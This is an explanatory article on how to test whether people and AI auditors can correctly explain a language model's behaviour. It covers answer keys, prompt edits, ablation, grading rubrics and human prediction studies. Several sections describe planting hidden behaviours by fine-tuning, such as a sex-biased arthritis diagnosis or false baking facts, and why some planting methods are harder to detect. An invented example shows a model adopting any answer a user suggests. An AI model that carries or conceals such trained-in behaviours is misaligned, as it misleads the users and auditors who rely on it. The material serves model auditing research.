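# Measuring how well people can explain what an AI model does: tests of correctness, time and effort

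## What does it mean to test whether people can explain a model?

Interpretability research studies what a trained AI model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Developers design the training procedure, which uses large amounts of data to set the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Nobody chooses those numbers by hand, so even the developers often cannot tell why a particular input leads to a particular output. Researchers have built many tools for producing explanations, but fewer studies check whether people who use these tools reach the right explanation and how long it takes them.

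Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, sometimes answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Suppose one person concludes that the model cannot compare decimals, perhaps because it treats the digits after the point as whole numbers and ranks 11 above 8. Another concludes that the error depends on how the question is laid out. Both explanations fit the wrong answer, so distinguishing between them requires changing the prompt, the text that goes into the model. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, ran the same question a thousand times in each of several layouts. The model was wrong every time with question-and-answer labels and never wrong with a plainer layout. These results fit the second explanation but not the first, because a model that could not compare decimals would have failed in both layouts.

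The second explanation is better but still incomplete. Sandoval also tried other pairs of numbers, and the model compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9, and 3.4 with 3.25 correctly in both layouts. Anyone who thought that layout alone caused the error would have predicted mistakes on those pairs too.

An *auditor* is a person who investigates a model to explain its behaviour, and an AI auditor is an AI agent that does the same. Auditors look for a *causal account*, an explanation of what produces a behaviour that also implies what would change it. *Legibility* is how readily people reach correct causal accounts of a model, measured by correctness, time and effort. A model's *architecture* is the design of its parts and connections, not the values it learns in training. Two models can share an architecture and differ in every learned value, so a finding about the legibility of one model does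 not automatically hold for its architecture.

The cause in a causal account can lie outside the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an inquiry into why successive ChatGPT models kept using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The mentions were concentrated under "Nerdy", a personality that users could select, whereas an internet fashion picked up by the models should have appeared fairly evenly across conversations. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. The Nerdy instructions alone could not explain the habit, because goblin mentions also rose, at nearly the same relative rate, in training samples without those instructions, and rose further in GPT-5.5, which never launched with the personality. OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy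 style. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, that reward tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them, and the habit then spread. On this account, the developer has to remove the reward and clean the training data as well as withdraw the personality.

Some researchers would want more than this from an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, by the kind of explanation it produces. According to a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), such an explanation must trace a continuous chain from cause to behaviour, yield testable predictions, and refer to real entities within the model. The goblin account makes testable predictions but names a reward, which is not part of the model.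 It is still a causal account in the wider sense.

In robotics, "legibility" has another meaning. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) explains that behaviour is legible when it reveals the agent's goal, and that a legible robot picks the movements that make its true goal most probable to someone watching. In the paper's example, an office robot that can never move back up a grid passes the last point from which it could have fetched the mail, so the watcher infers that it is going for coffee. This inference works only if the watcher believes that mail and coffee are the only options. A watcher who thinks the robot might be emptying the trash learns much less. Similarly, an auditor who never thinks of page layout as a possible cause will not test it.

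### What "interpretable" can mean

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to people in terms they can understand. They also complain that much of the field relied on people knowing interpretability when they saw it. This is a problem partly because people call an explanation good if it convinces them, helps them predict what the model will do, or accurately describes the model, and an explanation can do one of these without doing another.

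In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately describes how the model reached its decision. They give the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions. The generator learns to write what people find reasonable, but its training doesn't tie the text to how the model reached its decision. They argue that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

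Usefulness for prediction is easier to put a number on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define the utility of an explanation as a difference between two probabilities:

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

The subtraction matters because people can often predict many of a model's answers without an explanation. If they predict 80% of the answers by assuming that the model is usually right, and 82% after reading an explanation, the explanation has improved their accuracy by two percentage points. Researchers also call this kind of usefulness simulatability. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats it as a measure of how useful explanations are, but notes that it can also be seen as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person or a language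 model.

An explanation can be false and still lead to correct predictions, though. The auditor who thinks Llama cannot compare decimals is wrong, but will correctly predict its answer about 9.8 and 9.11 as long as the question-and-answer labels stay in place. An explanation can also be true without helping anyone predict what the model does, as with a printout of every number in the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a subtler case, involving a tool in which one component turns a model's internal activity into text and another rebuilds the activity from that text. The two components could end up using a private code, in which ordinary words stand for unrelated internal patterns. The text would then carry the right information, but no human could understand it.

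Faithfulness is the hardest of these to check. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results. A usable check must be able to refute the explanation, so it must rest on something the explanation cannot influence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites earlier work on explanation methods whose output stayed the same after researchers replaced a model's learned values with random ones, which means those methods were not describing what the model had learned. For tests on people, the equivalent safeguard is an *answer key*, an independent record of the true cause.

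### The parts of a model that an explanation can name

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a learned value called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as turning negative totals into zero. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the network's outputs. Here, a *unit* is one neuron or channel, and the network's internal activity is the set of numbers its units produce for a given input.

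Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer then makes two additions to that list. An attention step, which consists of several "heads" working in parallel, brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. Leaving aside some rescaling,

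new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

The parts of a transformer all add to the same list, so researchers can ask how much each part contributed. Barez and colleagues give this as a reason transformers suit this sort of analysis.

Single units are often hard to explain, since one unit may respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Researchers therefore also look for *features*, patterns of internal activity that each stand for one concept and may spread across many units. A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for finding them. It learns to convert the model's activity into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and to rebuild the original activity from that list. Its training penalises both inaccurate rebuilding and too many nonzero numbers. The nonzero numbers mark the few features that are active for each piece of text. These features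 have no names, so a person or another language model has to read the passages that activate each one and work out what they share. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features may be illusory or play no causal part in what the model does.

A *circuit* is the set of connected parts inside a network that carries out one task. A standard example is a circuit that continues a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also contains information about the B before it. At the last B, a second head uses this information to attend to C and raises the probability of C as the next token.

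Researchers check a claim of this kind by *ablation*, which means switching off or freezing part of the network to see what changes. The circuit is necessary for the behaviour if the behaviour gets worse without it, and sufficient if the behaviour continues when researchers overwrite everything else. Few circuits are small and also pass both tests cleanly, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

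### Experts, lay people and proxies

The strictest definition of an understandable model does not involve such tools. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model's learned values and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation behind its prediction. No family of models is inherently interpretable by this standard, because a very long list of rules or a very deep decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. How long is reasonable is a matter of judgement, but Lipton observes that human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. Language models are far outside that range. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion learned values, and at one multiplication per second a person would need more than two centuries to produce a single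 token. With models of this size, testers can only ask people to predict or explain the output without working through every calculation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort such tests into three levels according to who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do their real work with the help of explanations. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and the researcher measures whether their diagnoses improve. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to measure, as a baseline, how much explanations written by people help others do the same task. Human-grounded evaluation costs less because it uses simplified tasks that lay people can do. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and instead scores a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree, as a proxy for how understandable the model is. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments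 with people have validated that class of model.

The middle level covers tasks that measure different things. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input (a *simulation test*), or work out how the input would have to change to produce a different output. The last task is one form of *counterfactual test*. In the more common form, people predict how the output changes when the input or the model changes. Choosing the better explanation shows only what people find convincing, so a paper that uses only this task can accurately report a human evaluation without having tested whether anyone understood the model.

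### Five choices behind every test

Anyone designing a test of legibility, at any level, has to choose a model, a question for the auditor, an answer key, the auditor and their tools, and a measure of time or effort. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) made each of these choices explicitly in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Their "model" was a short set of if-then rules, which they wrote by hand to resemble rules that a machine might learn. Writing the rules themselves gave them close control over length and wording. The rules matched foods or medicines to imaginary aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The set was short enough for participants to read the entire model, which nobody can do with a language model.

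Participants had to predict a recommendation from the rules, check one that the system had supposedly made, or judge whether a change to one fact about the alien would alter the verdict on it. The rules determine the correct answer to each question, so the answer key could be derived from them. An open question such as "why does the model do this?" is closer to what an auditor needs to know but much harder to mark. The true cause of a language model's behaviour is usually unknown, so researchers who want an answer key often have to create one, for instance by deliberately training a behaviour into the model.

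The auditor and the tools should be considered together, because a result applies to the combination. Participants in the alien study could consult the rules and a dictionary of terms. The staff who investigated the goblins had usage data, training data and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which helped them compare outputs with and without the creature words. Expertise can also distort comparisons. Barez and colleagues note that an explanation may be clear to an interpretability researcher but unclear to a specialist in the field where the model is used, or the reverse.

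Lage and colleagues timed participants in seconds, from when the task appeared to when they submitted a response. They recorded accuracy separately and also asked participants to rate how easy the explanation was to use. Separate measures matter because someone can be fast and wrong, or find an explanation pleasant and misread it. How much time is acceptable depends on the job. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a decision at a patient's bedside with a scientific question over which someone may happily spend hours. In the goblin inquiry, OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025 and withdrew the Nerdy personality the following March. It published no working hours, so we can't tell whether those four months involved a few days of effort or several people's full-time work.

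## How can an explanation be marked right or wrong?

To get answers they can check explanations against, researchers can train a known behaviour into the model, edit the prompt and measure what changes, intervene on parts of the network, or build a network from a program they already have. Which explanations they can check depends on the method. For example, they cannot settle a dispute about attention heads by editing the prompt.

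### Behaviours planted by training

Researchers plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on a small dataset. The data may be conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, invented documents that describe it, or pairs of answers in which the preferred one shows it. The resulting model is often called a model organism. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained a model to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. The answer key is then a single sentence, and an auditor who arrives at it is right. The 2025 auditing game and AuditBench, a later collection of test models, use keys of this kind.

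Such a key records what the researchers trained for, which may differ from what the model learned. The medical model, for example, might have learned to diagnose arthritis in everyone. Wang and colleagues therefore check that the behaviour is common in cases that contain the trigger and rare in matched cases without it. Side effects are harder to deal with, because fine-tuning can change a model in ways nobody intended and the key lists none of them. If an auditor correctly reports a side effect, a grader who has only the training record will count it as an error.

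### Edits to the prompt

Explanations of behaviours that nobody planted can also be marked right or wrong, as long as they concern the prompt. The researcher samples many responses, changes one thing in the prompt, samples again and compares how often the behaviour occurs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report in *Would this change your answer?* that Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. Someone who blamed only the arithmetic would have wrongly expected no change.

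In an invented example, a multiple-choice prompt with four options includes the sentence "A professor told me the answer is B". The model answers B in 84 of 100 responses with that sentence and in 22 of 100 without it. One auditor thinks the model worked out B from the question, another that it defers to experts, and a third that it adopts any answer the user suggests. The drop refutes only the first explanation, because the other two predict it. To separate those two, the researcher restores the sentence but changes "a professor" to "my six-year-old". The model still answers B in 79 of 100 responses, as the third explanation predicts but the second does not.

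| Explanation | Rate of B with the hint deleted | Rate of B with a child as the source | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model worked out B from the question | about 84% | about 84% | wrong |
| The model defers to experts | much lower | much lower | wrong |
| The model adopts any suggested answer | much lower | about 84% | passes both tests |
| *Measured* | *22%* | *79%* | |

Researchers must choose how large a change has to be to count. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as making a difference if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as making none if it moves the rate by 15 or less, and they exclude everything in between. The 62-point fall in the example is large enough, and with 100 responses to each prompt its margin of error is about 11 points either way. With ten responses to each, the margin would be about 34 points. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*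 (2026) describes an experiment with ten responses per edited prompt, which is enough to notice that a common behaviour has vanished but not to measure a moderate change. The experiment defined the behaviour with a fixed yes-or-no question, so the definition stayed the same across edits.

The 22% also means that about 22 of the original 84 answers would have been B anyway, unless the hint also drives some answers away from B. "The hint caused this answer" is therefore false for roughly a quarter of the 84, and the test cannot show which ones.

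Prompt edits can't serve as an answer key when they change several things at once, or when any rewording changes the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a story whose protagonist changes from Sarah to Anna after trivial edits, and they filter out such cases. They also consider planted hints a narrow test, since the researcher knows in advance both the cue and the behaviour it affects. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that many valid edits can exist for a single case, so whoever supplies the explanation can show only the flattering ones. They found that such selection is hard to detect even with full access to the procedure. The person marking the explanation should therefore choose the edits, rather than the auditor who supplied it.

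### Interventions inside the network

An explanation that names a part of the network needs a test on that part. Barez and colleagues turn the two standard questions, whether the part is necessary and whether it is sufficient, into scores:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the part ablated ÷ normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with everything except the part ablated ÷ normal performance

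If a model normally gets 90% of answers right, 30% with the part ablated and 72% with only that part intact, the part's necessity is 0.67 and its sufficiency is 0.8. Removing any large piece of a network may do damage, so Barez and colleagues compare these scores with those of randomly chosen parts of the same size. They also measure how specific the effect is, since a part whose removal disrupts every behaviour does not explain any one of them.

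Redundancy can make these tests inaccurate. If two parts can each do the job, ablating either one leaves the behaviour intact, so both get a necessity score near zero and an auditor who correctly names one of them is marked wrong. The result also depends on what the researcher substitutes for the missing activity, such as zeros, an average, or the activity from another input. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) notes that these choices give different results, so the answer key has to specify one.

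Some auditors go further and propose a whole algorithm. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out four conditions for such an account, which they call axioms. The auditor divides the network and the proposed algorithm into the same number of steps, and supplies a way to translate the network's activity into the algorithm's symbols and back again. On nearly all inputs, the following must then hold:

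1. Running the algorithm from the start up to any step gives the same symbols as reading them off the network at that step.
2. Any single step of the algorithm, when it starts from what the network has computed so far, gives the same symbols as the network's own step.
3. Replacing the network's opening steps with the algorithm's, up to any point, leaves the final output unchanged.
4. Replacing any single step of the network with the algorithm's also leaves the final output unchanged.

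"Nearly all" means a proportion of at least 1 − ε. Researchers estimate the error rate ε by counting failures on a set of test inputs, which takes little work.

The steps need to be tested together as well as one at a time, because errors can build up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 3% of inputs, the whole algorithm could be wrong on as many as 30%. Palumbo and colleagues note that a well-known analysis of a network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) gave evidence only about individual steps. They applied all four conditions to that network and to a small transformer trained to determine whether a logical formula can be true. They report that the transformer's early layers parse the formula and its later layers test different assignments of true and false. They regard the conditions as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and they leave open whether a person could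 understand an algorithm that satisfies them.

### Networks compiled from a known program

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about internal causes by building the network themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to what attention heads and MLPs can do. One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. In the compiled network, an MLP checks whether each token is an x, and an attention head averages the results over earlier positions. The compiler also reserves separate space for each variable and arranges the parts in layers. Researchers then have an answer key that gives both the algorithm and the location of every step.

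But compiled networks look very unlike trained ones. Gupta and colleagues note that most of their weights are zero and that their features never share space, though features in trained networks often seem to. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training them to work with fewer dimensions. A compressed network for sorting numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the outputs of its layers had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 is a perfect match. It used a different code for the position each number should move to, so the program no longer described it exactly. Lindner and colleagues treat tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar" for an interpretability method.

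InterpBench provides 86 transformers with known circuits to check explanations against. Their weights are much closer to those from ordinary training, though their tasks are still small. Gupta and colleagues trained these networks while swapping internal activity between inputs. A swap inside the intended circuit had to change the output as the corresponding swap in the program would, and a swap outside it had to leave the output unchanged.

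Language models can now write such networks directly. In Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, GPT-6 Astra wrote a network that plays the video game Breakout, using 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486. Two AI auditors, Astra itself and Claude Opus 5.5, translated the weights back into code without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both matched the design that Astra had described when it wrote the weights. The method works best when a short program can do the task. On handwritten digits, Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design. Goworek and colleagues add that the relevance of written networks to trained ones has not yet been established.

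### Grading a written account

Auditors usually write their explanations in prose, and these are seldom entirely right or wrong. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) graded explanations of behaviours trained into models from 1 to 5. For a model trained on false facts about baking, an explanation that identified only the topic scored 2. Higher grades required specific facts, such as an instruction to bake at 450 degrees. The scale thus separates explanations that identify the topic from those that would let someone predict the model's answers.

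A rubric for the arthritis model could look like this:

| Criterion | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | up to 3 | naming the patient's sex as what changes the diagnosis |
| Scope | up to 2 | saying that the shift is towards rheumatoid arthritis, and for women |
| Predictions | up to 5 | predicting the model's answers to new cases better than someone without the account |
| False claims | −1 each | naming a cause that makes no difference when tested |

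Without the last row, an auditor could score well by listing every suspicion. An auditor who names sex, age, race, weight and insurance status has included the true cause, but would lose four points if the other factors made no difference. The grader should test these extra claims by editing the prompt before deducting anything, in case one of them describes a real side effect of the fine-tuning.

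Graders need to know the answer key, but not who wrote an account or which tools that person had. The auditor must not know the key. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) had one language model investigate without knowing the planted behaviour and another, which knew it, mark the result. They also applied the judge for one behaviour to models trained to show a different one. Any credit the judge gave in these cases was undeserved, so this check measured how generous the marking was.

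Agreement between graders also has to allow for chance. If two graders each pass 80% of accounts at random, they will agree on 68% of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure that Barez and colleagues suggest for comparing people's interpretations, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two such graders who agree on 84% of accounts have a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Minder and colleagues compared several language models as graders and found no credible difference in their grades. This is evidence that the models grade consistently with one another, but they could still all make the same mistake that a person would catch.

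### When several accounts fit the same behaviour

A rubric with a single correct answer assumes that no other answer is correct. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be calculated in several ways. For example, "A or B, but not both" gives the same answers as "A without B, or B without A", but through different intermediate steps.

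Méloux and colleagues first listed the possible circuits in the network and ran each one alone. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to interpret its units as logical operations that fitted the units' activity. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 altogether. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted, with a total of 159 different mappings onto the network.

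As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, which suggests that networks trained on more tasks may have fewer competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models differ drastically from these toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

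One reply is that an explanation needn't be unique if it is good enough for its purpose. Graders could mark explanations by their predictions, including predictions of what happens when someone intervenes on the network, and give equal marks to those that predict equally well. Graders who want a single explanation could choose the simplest, but in these experiments that criterion did not leave just one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation. They see more promise in stricter criteria, which would require an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states or justify what it leaves out. Palumbo and colleagues' axioms test whether an explanation fits, with strict requirements for its intermediate steps, but they don't test whether a different explanation would fit equally well.

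This difficulty mainly affects explanations of internal mechanisms. The effect of deleting a hint from the prompt is the same whichever of the 85 circuits one prefers. Graders can therefore use a single answer key when an audit is about causes in the prompt. If the audit is about circuits, they should accept any explanation that passes the same intervention tests.

### How the planting method affects the result

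A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that a model picked up in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues measured the difference in internal activity between 33 fine-tuned models and their originals on the first five tokens of web pages unrelated to the planted behaviour. The average difference still often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI auditor that had this information and could send the models five prompts identified the broad training objective for 91% of them, compared with 39% for an auditor that could send fifty prompts but lacked the information.

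Overfitting is the suspected cause of the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model. If every fine-tuning example is about cakes, the model can do slightly better in training by representing cakes all the time. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. An auditor who succeeds on a narrowly trained model may therefore be relying on a trace that would be absent from a natural case.

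Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it: belief in false facts about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that a given behaviour appeared at nearly the same rate with every method. Otherwise, a method might have seemed easier to audit only because its models showed the behaviour more often. This produced 61 models. The team made another 96 by distillation, in which a fresh model learns from the answers of one that already has the behaviour.

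One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. An AI investigator using it identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in models distilled from them. When the original model had learned from preference pairs, the investigator identified the behaviour in its distilled copies only 5.6% of the time. The researchers also built behaviours into OLMo's original preference training instead of adding them afterwards. This is closer to how a model might acquire a habit by accident, and these behaviours were also hard to find. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the results, though the researchers checked this only for the baking facts.

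The obvious remedy, mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, has given inconsistent results. Minder and colleagues found that one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones greatly weakened the traces. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of each. In their eight comparisons with the activation oracle, mixing made the behaviour harder to find in two, easier in two and about as hard in four.

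Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these models, they found that the logit lens, a simple tool that converts a model's intermediate activity into words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). In another published collection, the training had taught models to answer only "yes" or "no", and one gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. This puts an auditor who interviews such a model at a disadvantage, regardless of how well the behaviour is hidden.

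All these auditors were AI systems, and the models in the *Lottery* experiments had only about a billion learned values, so the effect on people who audit larger models could be bigger or smaller. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models that were made by several methods and show the behaviour at the same rate. Comparisons of architectures need the same precaution, because the methods that made a behaviour easiest to find sometimes differed between OLMo and Gemma.

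## Can people predict what a model will do?

In simulation tests, people predict a model's output, and in counterfactual tests they predict how it will respond to a change. The tester finds the correct answers for both by running the model. How well people do depends on what they can see, which at most is the entire model.

### Working through a whole model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 participants online and kept the 930 who answered an addition question correctly and said they had made a full effort. Each participant worked with three small models trained on made-up data. One was a decision tree, drawn as a flowchart. Another was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The last was a neural network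 with three units in its only hidden layer. For the logistic regression and the network, participants worked through the arithmetic line by line on a worksheet.

Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one input. Slack and colleagues then changed one number in the input and asked for the new answer. For the two worksheet models, participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks to redo them in, so they had to judge whether the change would matter. Half of the correct answers were "yes" and half of the changes altered the answer, so guessing would succeed half the time on each question.

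| Correct answers out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| "What if" question | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

These percentages overstate how many participants could simulate the models, because lucky guesses count as correct. If everyone either knew the answer or tossed a coin, 60% correct would mean that only about 20% could simulate the network. The same calculation gives 27% for logistic regression, 54% for trees, and 7% for the network on the "what if" question.

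Slack and colleagues concluded that participants did no better than chance on that last question. They had considered 28 statistical tests, so they multiplied each p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme by luck alone) by 28, which gave 0.78 for the 499 correct answers. Without this correction, the p-value would have been about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05. A few participants may have been able to reason about the network, but clearly most could not.

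On the simulation question, the difference between the network and the logistic regression was too small to rule out chance. A small difference is plausible because participants followed the same kind of worksheet for both models. The network's worksheet was longer, though, and some participants spent more than half an hour on it.

Slack and colleagues also wanted a measure of difficulty that would not require new participants each time. They counted the basic operations that a computer performs when it runs the model on a given input. At each branching point in a tree, the computer looks up a value, checks whether the path has ended and makes a comparison, which adds up to three operations. Reaching the end takes two more. In their example, one input passes five branching points and another passes ten:

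3 × 5 + 2 = 17 operations

3 × 10 + 2 = 32 operations

Both inputs go through the same tree, so some of a model's decisions can be much easier to follow than others.

Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, with every type of model. Accuracy clearly fell as operations increased only for trees. The logistic regressions and networks covered narrower ranges of operations that did not overlap, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more operations from the effect of model type.

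### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Counting operations means treating every step as equally hard. Lage and colleagues tested whether that is true in their experiments with rules about aliens, by changing one kind of complexity at a time. Going from one new concept to five slowed people down the most, by around 20 seconds. Longer explanations added about 10 seconds, and repeating the same terms in more of the rules added a few seconds at most.

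A concept here is a combination of conditions that the rules use more than once. For example, the rules might define "bad weather" as "windy and cold" and then use that name, or they might repeat "windy and cold" every time. Naming the combination makes each rule shorter, but participants were about 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules contained the full combination. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the explanation harder to scan.

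None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking more time. The analysis also covered only the 367 of 900 recruits who had passed practice questions, and this selection raised accuracy from the start. If the experiment had recorded only right and wrong answers, complexity would have seemed to have no effect.

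Participants made more mistakes on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions and took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them, although they were given the same kind of rules for both.

### Seeing inside a model and noticing its mistakes

People might want to predict a model's output so they can tell when to rely on it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied how well people do both in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that added up weighted features. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw the weights or did not. All versions gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so differences in people's answers came from how the experiment presented the model.

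In the first two experiments, participants guessed the price the model would predict before seeing its prediction. They came closest when they could see the weights of the two-feature model, which in the first experiment were $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. They did worst when they could see all the weights of the eight-feature model, worse even than people who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, but the result appeared in both experiments. Showing people how a model works may therefore help them predict its output only if there is little enough to take in.

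Seeing the weights had a drawback even with the small model. The model priced one test apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too high because it added $350,000 for each extra bathroom. Participants who could see the weights corrected this price less than those who could not, even though they had the information needed to spot the mistake.

The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but seeing the weights made no significant difference to participants who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. The participants were lay people using one simple model, so experts might behave differently. Still, the experiments are a reason to test separately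 whether people can predict a model and whether they can tell when it is wrong.

### What an explanation adds

With large neural networks, most tests give people explanations of some of the outputs instead of the whole model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured what such explanations add by testing the same people before and after they saw them. Their simulation test had four steps:

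1. Participants study 16 examples, each with the correct answer and the model's answer.
2. They predict the model's answers to 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They go back to the 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. They predict the model's answers to the same new inputs again.

The change in accuracy between the second and fourth steps is the estimate of how much the explanations helped. In the counterfactual test, which was shorter, participants saw an input, the correct answer, the model's answer and an altered version of the input, and predicted the model's answer to the altered version. They then predicted again with an explanation of the model's answer to the original input.

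Several precautions kept people from scoring well for the wrong reasons. Participants never saw explanations of the answers they had to predict, because some explanations give the answer away. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants could not succeed by working out the correct answer themselves. Half of the alterations left the model's answer unchanged. Participants had to answer every question, because otherwise an explanation that covered only a few easy cases could have looked effective.

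Everyone answered the questions first without explanations and then with them, which is a weakness in the design because a second look might improve people's answers by itself. Measuring that effect would require another group who answered twice without explanations.

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions of two neural networks' answers from 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Without explanations, the students correctly predicted 63% of the answers about reviews and 71% of those about incomes. Two of the five kinds of explanation clearly improved accuracy in at least one test. LIME, a method that lists the most influential words or facts with estimated weights, raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points (margin of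 error 9). Explanations that showed a similar known example raised accuracy by 10 points (margin of error 9) when students predicted a network's answer to an altered version of an input.

Hase and Bansal reported twenty such comparisons. If no explanation had worked, about one of the twenty would still have passed the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance, so the two gains are only moderate evidence. The margins of error were also wide enough that the other methods could have had real benefits that went undetected. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they would answer correctly.

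In one of the failures, the model had classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. After Hase and Bansal replaced several words, including "bittersweet", which became "teary", the model classed the sentence as negative. Even with explanations, participants predicted this change in only 7 of 13 responses. One explanation had listed "bittersweet" as enough for a positive answer, but it didn't show what the model would do without the word, which a causal account would have shown.

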